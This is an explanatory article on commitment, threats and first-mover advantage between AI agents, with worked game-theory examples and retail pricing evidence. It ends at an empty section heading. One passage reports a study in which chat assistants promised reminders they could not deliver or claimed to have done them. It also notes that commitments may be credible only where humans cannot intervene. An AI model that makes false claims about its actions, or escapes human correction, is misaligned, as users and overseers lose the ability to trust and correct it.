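# Commitment and first-mover advantage between AI agents

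## What commitment is and why moving first can matter

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a commitment binds someone to a course of action so that abandoning it is impossible or brings a penalty. Giving up options in this way helps in many negotiations and conflicts because the other side must then adapt to a choice that will no longer change. The side that commits first often gets the benefit, which economists call a first-mover advantage. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are programs that act with some independence for a person or organisation (the agent's principal). When two agents with different principals want the same thing, the agent that decides who gets it is often the one that can bind itself first and convince the other that it has done so.

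### Two agents and one server

Suppose that agents A and B work for different companies and want the same server for the same hour. Each either Insists on having it or Yields. If both Insist, they block each other and earn nothing. If both Yield, they share the hour and earn 3 each. An agent that Insists against a Yielder takes most of the hour and earns 4, which leaves 1 for the other. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

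| | B Insists | B Yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A Insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A Yields** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Under simultaneous play, each agent chooses without seeing the other's choice. The usual way to predict the result is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why: if everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one agent would do better by departing from it, which would make the prediction false.

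Mutual Yielding has the largest total in the table, but it fails this test because either agent could switch to Insisting and get 4 instead of 3. Mutual Insisting also fails, since either agent could switch to Yielding and get 1 instead of 0. That leaves two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes: A Insists and B Yields, or B Insists and A Yields.

In the third equilibrium, both agents choose at random. If B Insists with probability *p*, A expects 4(1 − *p*) from Insisting and *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*, from Yielding. A is willing to randomize only when these are equal, which happens when *p* is one half. By symmetry, the same holds for B. Each agent therefore Insists half the time and earns 2 on average, and in 25% of meetings both Insist and neither benefits from the server.

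Nothing in the table favours A over B, so two agents that have never met have no obvious way to settle on one of the predictable equilibria, and the random one is a reasonable guess at how they will behave. The random equilibrium can be far more wasteful than it is in this game. Myerson analyses a similar game in which two claimants want an asset worth *V*, each loses *c* if they fight, and a claimant who defers gets nothing. In the random equilibrium, each claims with probability *V*/(*V* + *c*). If the asset is worth 99 and each loses 1 in a fight, they fight in about 98% of meetings, and each can expect to gain zero on average.

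Now suppose A commits to Insist before B chooses, and B sees this. A is the leader, the agent that commits first, and B is the follower, which picks its best reply to that commitment. B gets 0 if it Insists and 1 if it Yields, so it Yields. The leader gets 4, the follower gets 1, and they never collide. Four is the leader's Stackelberg payoff in this game, the most it can get by committing first to a strategy that the follower observes.

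Compared with random play, the fixed order raises the joint payoff from 4 to 5 and removes the conflict, but it lowers B's payoff from 2 to 1. How much B actually loses depends on what would have happened otherwise. If B was going to Yield anyway, it loses nothing, and if A was going to Yield, B loses 3. The leader-follower arrangement both reduces collisions and determines who gets the 4, so showing that it reduces collisions doesn't show that the split is fair or acceptable.

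Agents can also avoid collisions without commitment. Myerson points out that a recognised arbitrator, or a coin toss that both sides accept, can settle who claims and who defers without any enforcement. Once both expect the same equilibrium, neither gains by leaving it. With commitment, one of the two parties selects the equilibrium, and it will select the one it prefers.

### Where the idea comes from

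The leader-follower model is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934) for firms that compete on quantity. Suppose two firms have equal costs, and the profit on each unit is 4,000 minus the number of units they produce in total. If they choose simultaneously, each makes about 1,333 units and earns about 1.78 million. If one commits first, it makes 2,000 units, the other's best reply is 1,000, and the profits are 2 million and 1 million. Joint profit falls from about 3.56 million to 3 million, whereas leadership raised the total in the server game, so having a leader does not always benefit the pair.

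The example also shows why the leader has to be bound. Once the follower has settled on 1,000 units, the leader could increase its earnings to 2.25 million by cutting back to 1,500 units. A follower that foresaw this would not have settled on 1,000.

The broader claim, that giving up options can be a source of power, comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling and his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the book's second chapter, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The idea came to him in graduate school, he later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, and he then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations watching it at work. Myerson credits *The Strategy of Conflict* with pushing game theorists to study timing, information and commitment, which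 the models of the 1950s had largely assumed away.

Schelling's central example is the sale of a house. The buyer values it at $20,000, and the seller knows this, but the buyer wants to pay only $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says $16,000 is his limit, so he makes it his limit by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept the offer or refuse it. The bet is a commitment device, the general term for anything that binds someone in this way. A contract, money in escrow, fixed code or a slow update schedule can also be one.

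Schelling immediately noticed a weakness in his example. The seller can look for the third party and pay a modest sum for the buyer's release. This kind of commitment shifts the negotiation to whoever can grant the release, so it binds only to the extent that this person is hard to reach or unwilling to deal.

### Announcements, unseen moves and credibility

A commitment changes what other agents choose only if it is credible, meaning that they expect the committed agent to carry it out. Two things that resemble commitment lack this credibility.

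One is an announcement. In the server game, A wants B to Yield whatever A itself intends to do, since B's Yielding gives A 4 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 1. A would therefore say "I will Insist" in either case, so B learns nothing from hearing it. Schelling (1980), in the later edition of his book, explains that a move differs from talk because it incurs a visible expense or risk or narrows later choices, while talk may do none of these.

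A penalty on Yielding deters A only if it exceeds 1, because A gains 1 by Yielding when B Insists. If the penalty is smaller, B can Insist, knowing that A will still Yield.

Current language models often make promises they cannot or do not keep. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent 293 requests such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" to chat assistants in several configurations. In the most basic one, the assistant had no tools, ran only when the user wrote, and was not told about either limit. Four small open-weight models promised something they had no means of doing, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9% of responses. A frontier model did so in 4.4%, though it also graded its own answers. When given a scheduling tool, the frontier model still sometimes promised a reminder without calling the tool. The promises were made to users, not rivals, so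 the experiment does not measure bargaining behaviour. But it gives designers a reason to check what an agent's software can do before relying on what the agent says.

The other lookalike is acting earlier without being seen. The advantage of moving first depends on the order in which commitments become visible and irreversible, not on clock time. If A locks in Insist at nine o'clock and B chooses at ten without knowing this, B is in the same position as under simultaneous play, and A gains nothing by acting earlier. Schelling imagines two bargainers whose letters bind them on signature but take time to arrive. Each may sign before the other's letter comes, leaving both stuck with incompatible demands. Commitment races carry the same danger, because each agent gains by committing before the others.

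### Threats and promises

A's commitment to Insist is unconditional because A will Insist whatever the other agent does. An unconditional commitment could also fix the probability of each action instead of a single action. A conditional commitment binds an agent to a rule that makes its action depend on what another agent does or commits to. According to Schelling, an ordinary commitment gets an agent the first move, while a threat commits the agent to how it will make the second move.

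A threat is a conditional commitment to harm another agent unless it complies, even though carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. A householder who says he will call the police on a trespasser is describing what he would want to do anyway, which Schelling prefers to call a warning. If he says he will shoot the trespasser, he is making a threat, because he would rather not do it. Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain a concession that the target would not otherwise make. Schelling also rejects the intuition that carrying out a threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. The owner of a new car can threaten to ram an old one, and if the other driver believes it, the threat works without a collision.

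A promise is the friendly counterpart of a threat, a commitment to benefit another agent, at some loss to oneself, if that agent complies. People need the power to make promises as much as they need protection from threats. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but no one would lend the corporation money or sign a contract with it if it couldn't be sued.

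The server game involves both a promise and a threat if A commits to a rule instead of an action: Yield if B Yields, Insist if B Insists. B sees the rule and moves first. It can Yield and earn 3 or Insist and earn 0, so it Yields, and the agents reach the outcome with the highest total, 3 each. Each half of the rule requires A to act against its interest once B has moved. If B has Yielded, A would rather Insist and take 4, so that half is a promise. If B has Insisted, A would rather Yield and be 1 better off, so that half is a threat. The 3-each outcome therefore depends partly on a threat. A self-interested leader would not choose this rule, because it can earn 4 by committing to Insist.

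### What is different about software agents

Human negotiators have long tried to bind themselves by sending someone else. Schelling describes a principal who gives a bargaining agent instructions that nobody can change in time, and shows the other side that they are fixed. A principal who deploys an AI agent can do much the same by freezing its code and leaving it to run. This costs far less than sending a delegation somewhere it can't be contacted.

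*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists further differences between AI agents and people. Another agent can in principle read a program's code, but no one can read a human opponent's intentions. If the code is closed, a tester can still run the program many times on different inputs and see what it does. Software can also make some commitments that people cannot, such as reliably erasing what it has learned about a trading partner. Operators can also copy software easily. Schelling observed that a union with many negotiations ahead can resist a concession more convincingly than an employer with only one, because conceding would weaken the union's position in its other negotiations. An agent that runs as thousands of copies may be in the union's position.

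Software is still not credible by default. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitment through inspected code has problems when the other side cannot inspect all of the code or when someone modifies it afterwards. Human oversight can also weaken credibility. If A's principal can order it to Yield, B may Insist and wait for the order. Hammond and colleagues conclude that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives principals a reason to give up their ability to intervene, as the builders of automatic retaliation systems did.

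Hammond and colleagues' main claim about commitment is that the ability to commit is "dual-use", because whatever makes an agent's promises believable can make its threats believable too. There is some experimental evidence for the benefits. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents bargain while moving towards goals in a game, and found that enforceable contracts the agents had negotiated themselves could produce better cooperative outcomes than ordinary trading. Hammond and colleagues use ransomware as an example of the harms. A victim pays more readily if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data afterwards, so a believable promise makes the extortion profitable. Mutual inspection can also help or harm. According to a survey passage in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*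 (2025), agents that can simulate each other may come to cooperate where distrust was the only obstacle, but simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

The argument for the dual-use claim is based on how commitment works and supported by examples. It does not include an estimate of how often the harmful use will win out, which will depend on the encounter. Binding oneself can even protect against threats. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock, so a robber has little to gain by threatening the driver. Anyone who designs or judges a meeting between AI agents therefore has to find out which of them can commit first, how to arrange and enforce the order, and whether the arrangement limits threats and escalation or only determines who profits from them.

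## Finding out which agent can commit first

Real systems rarely come with the leader and the follower labelled, so a designer has to work out the roles from how the agents are built and run. Four questions usually settle it:

1. Who can change what each agent does after deployment, and how quickly?
2. Can the other side see what an agent has committed to, and check that it will last?
3. Is the other side already bound?
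4. Which agent changes its action less often?

An agent leads if its action stays fixed long enough for the other agent to see it and reply, and the other agent is still free to reply. If neither agent meets both conditions, the game is simultaneous.

### Who can still change the agent

The principal's staff can edit a deployed agent's instructions, the model's supplier can replace the model with a new version, and an agent that keeps notes from earlier encounters may change its own behaviour. Any of these changes could undo the agent's commitment, just as the third party could release Schelling's house buyer from his bet.

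A commitment only has to last longer than the other side can wait. Suppose A has locked in Insist, but its operator can reverse this in ten minutes. If B can wait fifteen minutes before the server hour starts, B has reason to Insist and wait for the reversal. If the reversal takes a day, B can't wait that long.

A principal can also commit by giving its agent goals that differ from its own, which economists call strategic delegation. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) mentions the standard business case, in which owners pay managers for a mixture of revenue and profit. This commits the firm to behaviour that does not maximise its profit, which can lead to higher prices. In the server game, A's principal could deploy an agent that loses 2 points whenever it Yields. This penalty outweighs the 1 point the agent could gain by Yielding, so it Insists whatever B does.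 If B can read the scoring rule, B Yields and A's principal gets the 4 points.

Secrecy undermines this, because if B cannot read the scoring rule, A's principal will privately choose whichever rule suits what it expects B to do. If the principal expects B to Insist, it does best with a rule that makes A Yield. B therefore has to reason about the principal's interests, just as it would if the principal were playing in person, and the two sides are back in simultaneous play. In a 1991 article, the economist Michael Katz examined delegation under contracts that rivals cannot observe.

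Publishing the instructions helps only if there are no hidden ones. A's principal could publish "always Insist" and privately add "but Yield if B has not moved by 8:55". If B suspects that the second instruction exists, it will wait. Agents built on language models are particularly vulnerable to this problem. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that such an agent's goals and private information come from its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and other private context. Showing B a prompt therefore proves little unless B can confirm that it is complete and in use.

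### What the other side can see

A leader's choice cannot influence a follower that sees nothing, but most real followers see something, with occasional errors. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) concluded that even slight noise in the follower's view of the leader's choice eliminates the first-mover advantage.

The two firms from Stackelberg's model show how this can happen. Suppose each can choose only between two outputs. The table gives profits in millions, with the leader's first:

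| | Follower makes 1,000 | Follower makes 1,333 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader makes 2,000** | 2.00, 1.00 | 1.33, 0.89 |
| **Leader makes 1,333** | 2.22, 1.67 | 1.78, 1.78 |

With a perfect view, the leader makes 2,000 and the follower answers with 1,000, as in the full model.

Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's output 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader makes 2,000, it will treat any reading of 1,333 as a mistake and still make 1,000. But then the leader can cut its output to 1,333 and earn 2.22, so the follower was wrong to be certain. If neither agent randomizes, the only equilibrium is for both to make 1,333, as they would if the follower saw nothing.

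Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If players can randomize, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In this equilibrium of the example above, the leader makes 2,000 99% of the time and 1,333 otherwise. A reading of 1,333 is then as likely to be a real cut as an error, so the follower can't dismiss it as an error. After that reading, the follower makes 1,333 itself about 51% of the time, just enough to remove the leader's gain from cutting. The leader earns about 1.997 million on average, almost the full 2 million.

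*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the defence to games with more players. It found that, except in games with special payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* used four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. So an occasional misreading is a poor reason to conclude that a leader has lost its advantage. A better test is whether the follower acts on what it reads or has already decided what to do.

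In the server game, noise causes a different problem. The outcome in which A Insists and B Yields is still an equilibrium, because A's best reply to Yield is to Insist. But noise also brings back the outcome that A's commitment was meant to exclude, in which A Yields and B Insists. If B is convinced that A will Yield, it can dismiss a reading of "Insist" as an error and Insist itself, and A's best reply is then to Yield and get 1.

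A follower may also have to pay to observe the leader. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observation produces the same equilibrium payoffs as no observation. A follower that is sure what it would see has no reason to pay, and once it stops looking, the leader has no reason to keep to its plan. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an exception in a contest where the follower can buy a more or less precise signal. That contest has an equilibrium with randomization that fully preserves the value of commitment. A designer who wants the leader's commitment to count can avoid the problem by delivering it to the follower automatically and at no charge.

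### Whether the other side is already bound

A may be ready to commit and perfectly visible, but it cannot lead if B committed first. If B has already committed to Insist, A's commitment to Insist only guarantees a collision. Before binding itself, A has to check for B's existing commitments, including those made to others, such as a promise to B's own customers that it will have the server.

B can also bind itself by making sure it never learns what A has done. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007) tested this with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. Two people took turns demanding part of 100 points, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. If the second person sees the first demand, theory predicts that the first person will take nearly everything, because the second does better to accept the remainder than to get nothing. But in one treatment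 the second person could irrevocably refuse to look, and the first was told of the refusal before making a demand. Refusing makes the game simultaneous, and the natural prediction is then that each person demands half.

In another treatment, the first person did not know whether the second had refused the information. A refusal could not influence the demand, so the second person was better off looking. Participants eventually learned the predicted choice in both treatments, but took much longer to learn to refuse information than to accept it. Poulsen attributes the delay to a habit of assuming that information is always useful.

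A principal can easily keep its software agent from seeing another agent's commitment by removing the data feed or having the agent discard messages until it has moved. Anyone who assumes that B will follow should therefore confirm that B receives A's commitment and can still act on it. If B's principal has cut the feed and A knows this, A cannot expect B to follow.

### Which agent updates more slowly

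When both agents keep adjusting to each other, neither makes a single first move, and which one leads depends on their relative speeds. The slower agent usually leads, because the faster one has time to find its best reply between the slower agent's moves. The slower agent therefore has to choose its action knowing that the reply will come.

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied a company that uses a model to classify people who try to influence the result. They proved that when both sides learn over time, the company can choose who leads by choosing how often it updates the model. The process converges to the outcome in which the company leads if it updates much more slowly than people adapt, and to the outcome in which the people lead if it updates much faster. Researchers had generally assumed that the company leads,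 since it publishes a model and people adapt to it.

The running example is spam. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it. If the company retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them, and they do best to write emails that will make the retrained filter as favourable to them as possible. Drivers on ride-sharing platforms have sometimes exploited a pricing algorithm that reacts much faster than they do in the same way. They logged off together so that the algorithm registered a shortage, then returned once fares had risen.

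The proof requires a large gap in speed and a slow side that learns to take the fast side's reply into account. Even without such learning, the slow side is in the leader's position, because the fast side plays a best reply to each of its actions, but the slow side may not get the leader's payoff. For example, a seller that sets its price weekly by looking only at its rival's current price is slow but doesn't exploit its lead.

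The faster side can also benefit from following. In one example from Zrnic and colleagues, a company predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their measured features up to a fixed limit. I applied the paper's formulas with a limit of 2 standard deviations and a true relationship of strength 1. If the company leads, its avoidable error is 0.40 and the people raise their predicted outcome by 0.40. If the people lead, both sides do better, as the error falls to 0.25 and the people's gain rises to 0.50. There is also less wasteful manipulation, because the people shift their features by only 1 standard deviation. A larger shift would make the company give those features less weight. If the limit is below 1 standard deviation, the order makes no difference.

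Garrido-Merchán describes the link between slowness and leadership in machine learning terms. Many training methods run a slow outer loop around a fast inner one, and he treats the slowly changing parameters as the leader and the quickly changing ones as the follower. If both loops run at the same rate, the game is simultaneous and has a different solution. At the extreme, he equates a credible commitment with freezing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. He adds that a leader whose owner can retrain it has not committed, so credibility depends on how the owner runs its training.

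An agent with frozen weights can still change its actions. A pricing program may go unchanged for a year and still adjust its prices in response to a rival's every move, which makes it a follower on price. To find out which agent leads on price, one has to compare how often their prices change rather than how often their code is edited.

### What online retailers' prices show

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019, about 3.6 million observations in all. The retailers were Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, which the published results label A to E without revealing which is which. They differed greatly in how often they could change a price, and the slower ones charged more for identical products:

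| Retailer | When it changes prices | Average price compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – |
| B | Within the hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Daily, early morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | Weekly, early Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly, early Sunday | 33% higher |

The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have done so but didn't. In the 72 hours after a change by D, A made 0.77 more price changes for the same product than it otherwise would have, a 13% increase, and B made 0.32 more, a 34% increase. Neither increase began before D's change, which makes it less likely that all three were responding to the same news.

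MacKay and Brown argue that a slow retailer knows a fast one will undercut whatever price it sets, so cutting its own price wins few customers. It therefore sets a high price, and the fast retailer sets one a little lower. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, they stressed that this is not collusion, because each firm is doing the best it can given the other's speed. Fitting their model to the data, they estimated that average prices were 5% higher than under simultaneous pricing, profits were 10% higher, and consumer surplus (the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay) was 4% lower.

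The evidence for the reactions is stronger than the evidence that speed causes the price gaps. Five retailers are a small sample, and they differ in more than speed. Brown and MacKay used differences in package size to test whether shipping and distribution costs explained the gaps. They concluded that these costs were not the main cause, but acknowledge that differences in demand could also contribute. If their explanation is right, a leader-follower order reduces the conflict between the sellers, and buyers, who have no say in it, pay higher prices.

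### When agents choose their own timing

So far the speeds have been given, but a principal can often choose its agent's speed. Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) modelled this kind of choice by adding a stage before the main game in which each side decides whether to move early or late. If both choose the same time, they play simultaneously. If they choose differently, the early one leads. In the server game, with an average of 2 each from simultaneous play, the choice looks like this:

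| | B early | B late |
|---|---|---|
| **A early** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A late** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

A and B each do better by moving early, whatever the other does, so both move early, nobody leads, and the collisions of simultaneous play remain. Stackelberg's two firms would also both move early, because each would earn 1 million as the follower and 1.78 million in simultaneous play. When both sides do worse by following than by playing simultaneously, letting them choose when to move doesn't produce a leader and can start a race to commit.

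Price competition works the other way, because both sellers gain when one of them leads. In an example by Brown and MacKay, two sellers each choose between a slow schedule and one twice as fast. Each earns 1 if they choose the same speed. Otherwise, the slow seller earns 1.08 and the fast one 1.21. A seller whose speed matches its rival's can therefore gain 21% by switching from slow to fast, or 8% by switching from fast to slow, even though the second switch helps its rival more. In equilibrium the sellers choose different speeds, but the example doesn't determine which one will be slow.

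A difference between the two agents can determine which one commits first. In a 1999 paper on quantity competition, van Damme and Hurkens modeled two firms that could each commit to an output immediately or wait. Committing is riskier for the firm with higher costs, so they predict that the firm with lower costs will commit first. Their prediction assumes that firms settle on the less risky equilibrium when they are unsure what the other will do. AI agents may not do this, depending on how they were trained.

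These models also assume that an agent that moves early cannot move again. Brown and MacKay note that Hamilton and Slutsky do not explain how a firm could commit to moving only once. In a deployed system, someone has to check this assumption by finding out who can still change the agent.

### An hourly seller against a weekly one

Suppose two sellers use agents to price similar products. One agent can change its price every hour, the other only at midnight on Sunday, and each seller wants to know which agent can commit to a price first.

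The hourly agent can revise its price 168 times a week. The weekly agent cannot, but its staff may be able to override its price by hand. If they do so only to correct listing errors, the price is effectively fixed. If they do so whenever the hourly agent undercuts it, the weekly price is not a commitment, and the hourly agent will learn to expect a response. The record of past overrides is better evidence of commitment than the official schedule. A slow schedule is also more credible if it would be expensive to change. Brown and MacKay think the slower retailers they studied would need significant organisational changes to reprice as often as the fastest ones, even with the same hardware and software.

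The weekly price is on a public web page, so the hourly agent can read it automatically with almost no effort. It can also use a few months of saved prices to check whether the price changes only on Sundays. Occasionally misreading the page matters little as long as the agent responds to what it reads.

Either agent may already be bound. For example, the hourly agent might have a supplier contract that sets a minimum price, or it might have promised to match any competitor's price. It then can't freely choose its best reply, and the weekly agent should plan around the price the contract or promise will produce.

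*Which agent updates more slowly?* The weekly agent does, since the hourly agent updates 168 times a week. If the other answers don't prevent it, the weekly agent leads on price and the hourly agent follows.

The size of the lead depends on how quickly the hourly agent really responds. In the example that Brown and MacKay work through, neither seller has production costs, and each sells 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. Let *α* be the share of the week's sales that take place after the fast agent has had a chance to respond. The equilibrium prices are then 3/(3 − *α*) for the slow agent and (6 − *α*)/(6 − 2*α*) for the fast one. With sales spread evenly over the week, the formulas give:

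| Time before the fast agent responds | *α* | Slow agent's price | Fast agent's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole week (simultaneous play) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 72 hours | 0.57 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 1 hour | 0.99 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

The middle row is realistic because the fast retailers in the allergy data took about two to three days to respond to D's changes, even though they could reprice within the hour. An agent that can update hourly but usually takes three days to respond gives its rival a little under half of the price increase that full leadership would bring. The principals should therefore measure response time from past price changes instead of inferring it from the update schedule.

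The hourly agent could still commit first, through its pricing rule. Suppose its program always prices 5% below the weekly agent, its owner cannot change that rule for a month, and the weekly agent's principal has read it. The weekly agent still sets its price first each Sunday, but it does so in response to a rule that was already fixed. The hourly agent has made a conditional commitment, so it leads in the choice of pricing rule.

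## Calculating what leading is worth to each side

Whether an agent gains by committing first depends on how its payoff as leader compares with its payoffs as follower and under simultaneous play. The leader's payoff is the hardest to calculate because a leader can commit either to a single action or to choosing among its actions with set probabilities, and the right probabilities sometimes give it a higher payoff than any single action.

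### Finding the best commitment

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates this with a small game. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

When both sides move at the same time, Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it plays Left and each side gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 2.

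If the leader instead commits to playing Up 49% of the time and Down 51%, the follower expects 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right, so it still plays Right. The leader earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, and this approaches 2.5 as the probability of Up approaches 50%. The leader's extra 0.49 comes entirely from the follower, whose payoff falls from 1 to 0.51.

The follower has to know the leader's probabilities but not the result of the random draw. If it saw that the draw was Up, it would answer with Left, and the leader could not average more than 2. Security patrols meet this condition fairly naturally, since someone who watches an airport for weeks can learn how often guards visit each terminal but not where they will be today. A software agent could meet it by publishing its code and drawing random numbers from a source the follower can't read.

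Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method for finding the best odds in *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to* (2006). It takes the follower's actions one at a time. For each follower action *t*, it looks for the odds that pay the leader most, provided that *t* remains a best reply to them. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of leader action *s*, and *u* and *v* are the leader's and follower's payoffs, the problem is:

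- maximise the sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *t*)
- subject to the sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × [*v*(*s*, *t*) − *v*(*s*, *t*′)] being at least 0 for every other follower action *t*′
- with no *p*(*s*) below 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If no odds make *t* a best reply, the program has no solution and *t* can be ignored. The highest payoff among the remaining programs is the leader's Stackelberg payoff.

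Solving Conitzer's game takes two linear programs, one for each of the follower's replies. Let *p* be the probability that the leader plays Up. Left is a best reply when *p* is at least one half, and the leader then earns *p*, which is at most 1. Right is a best reply when *p* is at most one half, and the leader then earns 2 + *p*, which is at most 2.5. The leader therefore does best by playing Up with probability one half, which earns 2.5.

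In the server game, Yielding is B's best reply if A Insists at least half the time. A then earns 3 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that A Insists, so A's best commitment is to always Insist, for a payoff of 4. But any *p* above one half prevents collisions. If A Insisted 60% of the time, A would earn 3.6 and B 1.8, compared with 4 and 1 if A always Insisted. Whoever sets the rules of the encounter could hold A to a probability like this and preserve most of what B would otherwise lose, without causing collisions.

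Committing to odds instead of a fixed choice can also help both sides. In the two-output version of Stackelberg's model, the leader makes 2,000 or 1,333 units and the follower makes 1,000 or 1,333. The leader earns 2 million by committing to 2,000 units. If it commits to a fair coin toss between its two outputs, making 1,000 units is still a best reply for the follower. The leader then averages 2.11 million, and the follower averages 1.33 million instead of 1 million.

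Linear programming needs one program for each follower action, whereas trying out every combination of odds is impractical. A leader with ten actions and odds in whole percentages would have about 4.3 trillion combinations to check. Linear programming is fast here because there is one follower with known payoffs. With a third player, or a follower that may be any of several types, the problem becomes NP-hard, and no known method stays fast as the game grows.

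A leader may also promise payments to the follower. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, extended the method to leaders that commit to both the probabilities of their actions and a payment for each outcome. With two players, the method still takes one linear program per follower action. In one of their games, the leader can earn more than zero only by combining both kinds of commitment. It plays one action a third of the time and another two-thirds of the time, promises the follower 1 unit if a particular outcome occurs, and earns a third of a unit on average.

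### When the follower is indifferent

When the leader in Conitzer's game mixes its two actions at exactly even odds, the follower expects 0.5 from either of its own actions. The leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays Right but only 0.5 if it plays Left. The usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent follower chooses the action that is best for the leader. The weak version assumes it chooses the one that is worst for the leader.

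Assuming that an indifferent follower will choose the reply the leader prefers hardly affects how much the leader can earn in most games, because the leader can slightly change the probabilities of its actions to give the follower a strict reason to comply. The assumption matters more for which probabilities the leader should choose. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another, equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. They proved that if both sides' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one there is a single optimal commitment, which is stable if it is one action and unstable if it is a mixture of actions.

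The linear program shows why. When a leader's best commitment is a mixture, it would usually earn more by shifting the odds further in some direction if the follower's reply stayed the same. But the follower would switch to a reply that hurts the leader, so the best odds lie exactly where the follower is about to switch. Bulinski and colleagues showed that when the leader's payoffs come from a wide range, the best commitment is unlikely to be a mixture where the leader would lose only a negligible amount from a switch, although this doesn't prove that the loss is usually large.

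A leader can reduce its risk by committing to odds slightly short of the best ones. In Conitzer's game, playing Up 45% of the time makes Right better than Left for the follower by 0.10 and still earns the leader 2.45. The leader gives up 0.05 to guard against losing around 2 if the follower plays Left. This is sensible when the follower is a language model that sometimes miscalculates, or one that will accept a small loss to avoid being exploited.

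Whether the best commitment is a single action or a mix of actions also shows how strong the commitment device has to be. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if the best commitment is a single action, then outside special cases that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. In the server game, the leader gains nothing by switching from Insist once B Yields, so its commitment only has to convince B. In Conitzer's game, the leader would do better by always playing Up once the follower has settled on Right, so the device has to hold the leader to the probabilities it committed to.

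### What a leader is guaranteed

Committing to a single action can be a mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to Rock loses to Paper, but committing to equal odds over the three moves gives the opponent no advantage. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that if a leader can commit to any odds over its actions, its possible payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The same comparison holds for the game's correlated equilibria, in which a device privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation.

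The words "as a set" are needed because of ties. An earlier version, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), explains that the leader's payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in all but special games. Outside those special games, the leader's payoff is at least as high as in the best equilibrium of simultaneous play.

For Nash equilibria, suppose the leader commits to the probabilities it would have used in its favourite equilibrium. Every action the follower used there is still a best reply, and at least one of them gives the leader no less than the follower's old mixture did. If the follower picks that action, the leader has lost nothing, and committing to other probabilities may do better. For correlated equilibria, Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* merges the separate linear programs into one. Its constraints are the conditions for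 a correlated equilibrium, minus those that stop the leader from deviating. Removing constraints cannot lower the maximum, so the leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium.

The guarantee holds only if there are two players, the leader can commit to any probabilities over its actions, and the follower sees those probabilities and plays a best reply. A deployed system may not meet these conditions. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. The theorem also doesn't cover the follower's payoff.

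### When following pays better

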